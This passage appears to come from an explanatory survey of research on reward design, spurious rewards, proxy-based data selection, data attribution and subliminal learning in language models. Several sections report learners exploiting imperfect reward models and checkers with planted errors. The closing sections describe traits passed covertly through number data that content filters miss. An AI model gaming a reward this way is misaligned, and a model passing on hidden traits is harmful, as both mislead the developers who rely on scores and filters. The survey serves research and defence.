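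Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can avoid such traps with *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any route, the discounted potentials of the states in between cancel out, so if the final state has potential zero, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(start). In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to cell 3. The three steps to the right then earn bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and a step back from cell 1 to cell 0 earns −0.7. After discounting, the direct route and a route that steps back once both earn exactly 3 extra points. The route with the step back is still worse by 0.15, as it was without the bonuses, because it reaches the goal two steps later. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without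 this form will change the optimal policy in some environment.

The theorem covers the optimal policy for every learner, but not how soon a learner finds it. Shaping gives an agent that learns from the reward at each step useful feedback immediately, which can speed up its learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of future reward for every action, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the starting estimates. In GRPO, however, shaping without discounting adds the same amount to every answer in a group, and comparing the answers cancels it out, so the bonus has no effect on learning.

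### A better reward for a limited agent

In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward a designer should give an agent if only the outcome matters. They called this the *optimal reward problem*:

r* = argmax over r of E[ F(h) ], where h is the history that the agent produces when it learns or plans with reward r

F(h) is the designer's own score for that history, and the average covers the environments the agent may face. If the agent can always find the optimal policy, no reward works better than the designer's own score. Jonathan Sorg, with Singh and Lewis, showed that agents with limited foresight or a faulty model of their surroundings can do better with a different reward.

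Suppose a robot scores 10 for reaching a goal, minus 1 per step. A path along a cliff takes 4 steps and a path inland takes 6. The robot falls on one cliff trip in five, and a fall scores −20, but its planner assumes it never slips. The planner values the cliff path at 6 and the inland path at 4, so the robot takes the cliff path and scores 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 on average. If the designer adds a penalty of 3 for walking along the cliff, the planner values that path at 3, and the robot goes inland and scores 4. For a robot that never slips, the same penalty lowers the score from 6 to 4 by sending it inland. Potential-based shaping couldn't correct the robot that slips, because it adds the same total to both paths.

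The penalty's designer has to know how the planner is wrong, or try several penalties to find a good one. For language models, the equivalent limitation is usually that training stops after a fixed budget, long before the model reaches the optimal policy.

### Accuracy and variance of a reward model

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of training depends on *reward variance*. This is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the mean reward, taken over the answers the learner currently writes. It is high when the reward model gives those answers clearly different rewards. Developers usually judge a reward model instead by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly.

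They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. When the likely answers all get similar rewards, the gradient is close to zero. The higher derivatives are then small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

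Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the learner is right half the time, the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it is right 1% of the time, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, and the minimum training time is about 2.9 times as long (the cube root of 25). Since this compares two minimums, the actual gap can be much larger. Training time can be calculated exactly for a model with just two possible answers and an adjustable score for each. Going from 1% to 11% right answers takes that model about 58 times as long as going from 50% to 60%.

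A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have low variance for a given learner. The table shows two reward models and three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair | 0.98 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly, and B ranks gibberish above a fair answer. But for a learner that writes fair and good answers equally often and almost never gibberish, the variance is 0.0001 with A and 0.25 with B, and the minimum training time is almost 14 times longer with A. A learner that mostly writes gibberish and fair answers needs A, because B would push it towards gibberish. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that there are pairs of reward models and pairs of learners for which one learner improves quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second, while the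 other does the reverse. The proof covers only simplified learners that have a separate adjustable score for every answer.

They then tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion weights. A strong existing reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained five weaker ones to imitate it, using different mixtures of the learner's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. After one pass through the training prompts, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the learner's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, 0.94. Six reward models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to the sixth, which was built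 to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imitations raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and the true reward levelled off or fell as the learner exploited the imitations' errors. As in the robot example, the best reward for a limited amount of training may differ from the designer's goal.

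In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train learners from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model varied with the learner, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a learner can't identify the best one to train with. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every learner. Training on it raised its own reward the most, but the true reward didn't rise accordingly because the reward model was inaccurate.

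### Gains from random rewards

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, but it can still raise a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the required format added 13.8. With these uninformative rewards, the scores of two OLMo-2 models stayed roughly the same, and Llama models mostly failed to improve or got worse.

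Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Every uninformative reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

To test whether the habit of writing code caused the gain, the researchers made models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the Qwen model's score by 15.0 points and lowered a Llama model's by 21.6. One of the OLMo-2 models already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Strengthening a habit helps only if the habit works well for that model. The habit also doesn't explain the whole gain, because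 rewarding wrong answers gave the same gain on MATH-500 even when answers with code earned nothing.

### Rival explanations

GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of answers, so a coin-toss reward pushes every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that coin tosses can still strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how far training can change a token's probability before the model writes fresh answers. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they switched clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance.

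Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the opposite with the same model. Switching clipping off often improved the score. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at most about a seventeenth the size of the ordinary update. They concluded that clipping makes the model's answers less varied but is too weak to teach it anything.

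Chen and colleagues explain this by the strength of the model. If n answers in a group of G are right, correct rewards would give those answers a total push of n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards remove this push on average, so they argue that a strong model loses less. This helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise, since the average push from random rewards is zero at any strength. The formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 answers are right, so by this measure a very weak model loses as little as a strong one. Chen and colleagues add that, in strong models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

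Their experiments support the idea better than the formula does. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers improved its score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen mathematics model didn't make comparable gains. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a third explanation, that the models had memorised the test. But they also report signs that both the Llama base model and the stronger model had memorised test problems, so memorisation may have contributed to the Llama model's gain too.

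There is strong evidence that Qwen memorised MATH-500 problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither completed any from a newer set of problems. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

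In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for memorised answers. As the model trained with wrong rewards, it predicted the memorised answers better but the full text of problem and answer worse. Llama got worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time. Copying from layers up to the 20th recovered many of the answers that the model got right only after training, and the effect dropped sharply at the 21st. Scaling certain neurons in this region up or down raised or lowered the score on memorised problems.

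Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format considerably lowered the Qwen base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy the model had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with ordinary prompting, such as a prompt that includes solved examples.

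### Same answers, same coin tosses

None of these explanations accounts for the results of Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The first was from the end of the main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the second had seen 5 billion more, an increase of only about 0.13%. By the second checkpoint, the developers had switched to a curated mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text, a stage called *mid-training*.

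Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the answers. They trained each checkpoint on each set 16 times. For a given set, both checkpoints received the same answers with the same rewards.

| Answers written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
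| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from each set of answers. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because the same wrong answers earned rewards by chance for both checkpoints. It may still explain part of the difference between the two sets.

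The averages don't show how much the runs varied. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 on average. Random rewards seem to make a model's behavior drift, and only some learners can drift into much better performance.

Training with random rewards can raise a model's maths score even when the prompts contain no problems. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts took a checkpoint from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, all 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction presumably elicits a way of working that the updates can strengthen. Mao and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open and suggest that the model may only learn to produce its answers more reliably.

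They also trained checkpoints from across pretraining while the model wrote its own fresh answers. Early checkpoints hardly improved, even with correct rewards. The checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. The checkpoint from 5 billion tokens later gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards, mostly from four of eight runs. The effect of random rewards was not stable during mid-training. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

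The choice of prompts also changes the effect. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores rose. On 10,000 varied prompts, it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. The newer OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics after training on 100 mathematics prompts, but lost only two or three points on tests of general knowledge and following instructions. On varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed. Clay and colleagues conclude that a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do on that kind of prompt, which helped Qwen and hurt OLMo. The narrow sets also repeated each prompt far more often, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that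 of repetition.

### What the base model already does

When the reward is correct, the learner's existing tendencies matter for a simpler reason, which is that training can strengthen only answers the model sometimes writes. A base model's *coverage* is the probability it assigns to good answers.

Clay and colleagues measured the effect of coverage with a deliberately artificial task, rewarding models for writing a particular film quotation. The quotation is easy to write, so the models differed mainly in how often they wrote it before training.

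| Model | Frequency before training | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest of the four models learned nothing because it never produced the quotation, so it never earned a reward. After Clay and colleagues fine-tuned it to write the quotation 42.8% of the time, training with the same reward raised that rate to 100%. When they instead first trained each model to avoid the quotation, none learned to produce it again with that reward.

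Coverage limits learning less when the reward gives credit for partial success. Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50% with a reward that rose as the text came closer to the quotation, letter by letter. The drawback of such a *dense* reward is that near misses earn almost as much as the exact text. A model that wrote the quotation fairly often before training ended up writing it less often under the dense reward than under the plain one, so the better reward again depended on the starting model.

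Clay and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single competition problem that asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it 3.9% of the time at first and 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer only. When a second model gave credit for each of five steps in the solution, Qwen's success rate reached 92.2%. Some of its solutions combined steps in ways that the worked solution didn't, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning can only select among answers the base model already gives. But the dense reward required someone to know the steps beforehand, and building such rewards for thousands of problems would be much harder than for one.

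Partial credit didn't help a copy of the model that had first been trained to avoid the right answer. Its reward rose to about 0.6 as it learned the intermediate steps, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen progress, but the model still never gave the right answer.

### What to measure before choosing a reward

How often the learner already succeeds on the training prompts affects whether a plain reward for success is enough, so it is the first thing to measure. If an algorithm compares 16 answers at a time, 44% of the groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 3.52%, but only 7% do when it is 0.48%. Groups without a success give no update. Measuring low rates takes many samples. Even 600 answers without a success show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%. Where successes are too rare, the developer can add partial credit or first fine-tune the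 model on examples of the behaviour.

For a learned reward model, the developer should also measure accuracy and variance on the learner's own answers. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, the imitation reward model trained only on the public dataset ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on that dataset but 58.7% on the learner's answers. Learners trained with reward models that showed this pattern learned poorly and tended to exploit them.

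The harm from an error in an automatic checker also depends on what the learner does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes arithmetic experiments in which researchers planted errors in the checker. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage grew with how often the model used the triggering word before training and how much that word raised its reward. By this rule, the "python" error would be disastrous for a model that often writes code and nearly harmless for one that never does.

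Random errors are less dangerous, but learners differ in how many they can tolerate. In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

so training should work, more slowly, as long as J is above zero. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. There J is only 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4. The formula describes the checker and leaves out the learner, so it can't predict this difference.

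A developer also needs a control run to find out whether the reward is responsible for a gain. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing a new reward with random and format-only rewards on several model families. If random rewards produce most of the same gain, the developer has mainly learned something about the model. In the latest version of their paper, they add that the gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

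Short trial runs with several seeds can also show whether a reward will work on a given model, just as they would have shown that OLMo models stopped refusing some requests as they learned arithmetic. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%.

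These measurements don't require a theory of how the learner works, but they go out of date as the learner changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% after the model writing them became stronger.

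## Choosing and filtering training data

The value of a training document depends partly on the size of the model and on how developers train it. If another model wrote the document, its value can even depend on how closely the two models are related. Training data might still seem easier to judge than a reward, because developers can read a document before the model exists. They rely on this when they rank web pages by quality or delete harmful ones.

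### Ranking datasets with small models

Training a large model on every candidate dataset is too expensive, so developers train a small *proxy model* on each one, rank the datasets by the proxies' scores, and train the large model on the top-ranked one. They don't need to know how the models learn, as long as the ranking stays the same at the larger size.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to predict which training data will work better for larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 datasets, and scored them on ten multiple-choice tests. Predictions based on the scores of models with 150 million weights were right for about 80% of pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing. That still left about 60 of the 300 possible pairs wrong. Some of these pairs may have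 been close to ties, since for some datasets the scores of models trained with different random seeds had a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points.

The proxies' reliability varied greatly between tests. For ARC Easy, a set of science questions, proxies worked well with 1/100,000 of the computation used for the large models. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only proxies that did better than chance were partly trained copies of the large models.

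How developers score the proxies also matters, because small models often fail a hard test completely. On two programming tests, the proxies' accuracy was almost useless for ranking datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that a proxy assigned to the correct answer, about 80% of the choices were right. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry likewise found that proxies that did no better than guessing could still have losses that closely tracked those of a large model (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025). However, the loss has to come from a relevant task, because loss on general text is a poor guide to performance on specific tasks, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

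A proxy can also be too small. Khaddaj and colleagues compared proxies with a model of 760 million weights on six test sets. Proxies trained with 175 times less computation generally tracked the model well, but those trained with 370 times less tracked it less closely on two of the six sets. *Olmix* (2026) found proxies with a million weights unreliable for choosing data mixtures for models with a billion.

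Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of using scaling laws to choose between datasets by extrapolating from several model sizes. None made better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single small size with the same amount of computation. Scaling laws could have done better because one dataset can be worse for small models and better for large ones, and a ranking at a small size gets every such pair wrong.

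### Why small runs mislead

Small proxy models rank some datasets wrongly because of the learning rate. Researchers usually train all proxies at the same rate to make the comparison fair, but the team that trains the large model tunes the rate to the chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on a web dataset and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one common learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

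They explain this with a single training step. A step of size η changes the loss on test data by about

−aη + bη²/2

where a measures how well the dataset's gradient matches the test data's, and b how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose a is 1 and b is 100 for dataset A, while a is 0.9 and b is 20 for dataset B. With a step of 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00095 and B by 0.00089, so A looks better. With a step of 0.01, A lowers it by 0.005 and B by 0.008.

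When the steps are tiny, only *a* matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the proxies and a larger, individually tuned model from below 0.75 to above 0.92. Their proof that the ranking carries over covers only a simplified type of network, so for language models the method is suggested by a partial theory and supported by experiments. They also trained on each document only once.

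Developers repeat good data when they are scarce, which is another reason short trial runs mislead. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of high-quality text and plans a run of 8 billion tokens, half of them from this text. The run will go through the text 40 times. A trial run of 500 million tokens with the same mixture goes through it only 2.5 times, so the trial can't reveal the harm from repeating it too often. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by shrinking the high-quality dataset along with the run. In the example, the trial would use only 6.25 million tokens of the high-quality text and also repeat them 40 times.

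They tested this on a model with 1.17 billion weights, trained on a mixture of Wikipedia articles and ordinary web text. An uncorrected trial run with a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, recommending at least 85% Wikipedia when the best share was at most 15%. The corrected trial missed by 10 points. Extrapolating from two uncorrected runs worked about as well, but used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%. For the smallest model, with 30 million weights, a single corrected trial did worse than an uncorrected one.

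The best number of repetitions also depends on the size of the model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on a collection of scientific and mathematical text. Sixteen passes beat eight for a model with 50 million weights, but eight beat sixteen for models with 80 million and 520 million. At the largest size, eight passes won in all twelve paired runs and needed half as many tokens. To forecast such changes, they fitted the formula

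loss = A + B/√r + P·N·r

where r is the number of passes, N the size of the model, B and P constants, and A a separate constant for each size. More passes reduce the second term and increase the third, which grows with the model. By this formula, a model eight times larger should repeat the data a quarter as often. Its choices were good for models with 200 million weights on medical and legal text, but for the scientific text at 520 million it picked four passes when eight was better.

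Wang and Kanamori therefore recommend using small models to pick three candidates, then testing those at full size. In two experiments at each of two larger sizes, the shortlist contained the best of the seven options they had originally planned to compare. They estimate that this would take about a third as much compute as training the largest model on all seven.

Whether a document's quality score is high enough to keep it depends on the model being trained. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and tested keeping different shares of them. Keeping the top 3% worked best for models trained with 10²⁰ operations, and keeping about 10% worked best at 10²². The fitted curves put the best share at about 30% for 10²³. A page in the top 20% but not the top 10% is therefore worth leaving out for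 a small model and including for a large one. The ranking also depends on the goal. Selecting documents for ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten, but did worse than two other selection methods on 39 others.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Proxy runs compare whole datasets, while *data attribution* estimates how a particular model would change if it were trained without certain examples. Retraining without each example in turn would measure this directly, but a large model would need billions of training runs.

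*Influence functions*, which come from statistics, avoid retraining. Give every training example i a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Let f(w) be the result of interest after training with these weights, such as the loss on a test question. The estimate is

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂wᵢ

where f(1) is the result for the existing model, and the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ is the influence of example i. Removing the example subtracts its influence from f(1).

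For instance, suppose a model outputs the average of its training data, which are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average is 4, and the influence of the 10 is (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5. The estimated average without it is therefore 2.5, while the true average of the other three is 2. The estimate is off because the method measures the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight and extrapolates it linearly to complete removal. With thousands of examples, this error would be negligible.

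For a neural network, calculating the derivative is the hard part. The classical method assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, so it needs the trained model's gradients and the curvature of the surface at that point, but not the path training took. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that developers rarely train networks that far, and that the surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The method also tends to miss the combined effects of documents. If two documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing even though removing both would erase the fact from the model.

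In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead calculate the derivative through the whole training run. Each step computes the next weights from the current ones by a known formula, so they can use the chain rule to trace an example's effect from every step that used it to the final output. This requires almost complete knowledge of the run, including its starting weights, learning rates, algorithm and data order, which the OLMo branches showed to matter. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in how much each example counts, which sometimes requires adjusting standard procedures.

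To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion weights fine-tuned on instructions, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. So researchers can predict the effect of small random deletions almost perfectly if they know everything about the run.

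These predictions apply to one seed. For a model retrained with a new seed, the expected squared error is

(estimate − average result over seeds)² + variance over seeds

and no attribution method can reduce the second term. For the 100 BERT copies tested on swapped sentences, that term would be very large. A developer could average the estimates over several seeds, but this would give only the average effect of removing an example.

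Attribution through a whole training run requires training the model first, so to choose data for a large model in advance, developers would have to calculate attribution scores on a smaller one. Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether scores carry over, using an approximate method and image classifiers of different sizes. On ImageNet, predictions of the largest model's losses had a correlation of 0.21 with the actual losses when the scores came from that model, and 0.19 when they came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. Using a small model made the predictions only slightly worse, but a correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4% of the variation. Khaddaj and colleagues also caution that scores from more accurate methods might carry over less well.

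Weak scores can still help a developer select a whole dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues used them to choose pretraining text for a language model with 760 million weights. That model did much better on two tests than models trained on randomly chosen text. The benefit began to shrink only when the model that supplied the scores used a quarter of the computation.

For language models, researchers don't agree on which attribution methods work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a simple keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of filtering or reweighting data. So a developer who deletes the worst-scoring examples still has to retrain the model and check the result.

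### A trait hidden in numbers

Developers more often filter data by content, which can work well for keeping a model from learning about a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing text about a subject left models further and further behind unfiltered models on that subject as computation increased.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, a case in which content filtering fails. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe,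 2026), Cloud and colleagues also searched the data for the trait by having other language models judge the lists and by giving models the lists as examples in a prompt, but neither method revealed it.

Students built on a different base model didn't acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues explained this by shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting point by a small change Δ. Its outputs on any prompt then differ by about JΔ, where J records how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference from these outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

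Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. For small changes, the student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Its preference for owls is a, and its output on a number prompt is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, which also raises its output on the number prompt to 1. Training a student with the same starting weights only to give that output raises both of its weights to 0.5, so it also gains a preference for owls. If the student's base model were different and its output on the number prompt were b − a, the same training would lower a to −0.5, and the student would come to dislike owls.

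### Transfer between different models

The argument shows that shared starting weights favour transfer, but it doesn't settle whether transfer requires them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia models and OLMo models from the *DataDecide* collection. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on the teachers' numbers and control students on numbers from unmodified models. They repeated this with many training settings. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than every control was, and the median gain in those runs. The gain is the difference between a student and its matched control in the probability of naming the animal.

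| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo:** same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same pretraining data | 48% | 3.4 |
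| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Pythia and OLMo:** different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred under every condition, far more often than chance would explain, so it doesn't require shared weights, data or architecture. But transfer between different models was usually weak, and the medians overstate the typical effect because they include only runs that beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect in a particular run could still be strong. One Pythia student gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different starting weights and data order.

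Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base model in another kind of training, *on-policy distillation*. In this method, the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than a single sampled token. All students in this experiment gained. In a wider test, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in post-training.

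Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from 13 stages of pretraining and estimated how well each stage transmits a preference and how well it acquires one. The product of the teacher's transmission score and the student's acquisition score, corrected for how close the stages were, explained 90–97% of the variation in transfer among pairs left out of the fit. Models from some stages transmitted preferences well but acquired them poorly. A developer who tests a teacher only on a copy of itself could therefore see little transfer and wrongly conclude that its data are safe for other models.

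### What carries the trait

The simplest explanation for the transfer is that a teacher with a preference writes certain numbers more often. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training lists with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began an answer with each one. Training on these lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers among its answers removed most of the effect, which suggested that the order of the numbers transmitted the trait. What transmits the trait seems to differ between models.

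Other researchers have tried to trace the transfer to particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that a model's internal representations tie some tokens together, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer can happen without such ties. In their account, the signal comes from the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, and leaving these positions out of training mostly stopped the transfer. This locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain why a preference for owls changes those numbers, which is the question Zur and colleagues address.

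Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between animals and numbers is essentially an accident of the model's weights. If the link were meaningful, a cat lover might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken a meaningful link but strengthen an accidental one. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a trait when both models share them, but it doesn't explain transfer between models with different weights. Tang and colleagues' results also conflict with Hadley and Gultepe's conclusion that teacher and student must share their starting weights.

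Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with various preferences and measured how the probability of every possible answer changed. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own preference, and in 56.4% an answer from the same group did, such as a similar colour. A teacher that liked emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". All the students started from the same checkpoint as the teacher. Accidental links between preferences and numbers could still produce this pattern, which is more orderly than one might expect from them, if the model represents similar colours in similar ways. Liking similar colours would then change the numbers in similar ways.

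A student may also pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, the cat lover's students named cats in 42% of answers and the cat hater's students in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, however. Training on numbers also changed how the students represented pictures. When an image generator used a cat lover's student to interpret the prompt "My favorite cute creature", it drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often.

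### What a content filter can miss

A filter that looks for mentions of owls will find nothing to remove from a list of numbers. A more capable filter wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the same list can greatly change one model's preferences and barely affect another's. Whether the data are harmful depends partly on which model wrote them and which model will learn from them, so developers need to record where generated data came from.

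In on-policy distillation, a text filter also misses part of the training signal. Tang and colleagues screened the student's text for animal words, but the student still received the teacher's probabilities for those words. In an experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student shared a base model, possibly because the loss still included related words.

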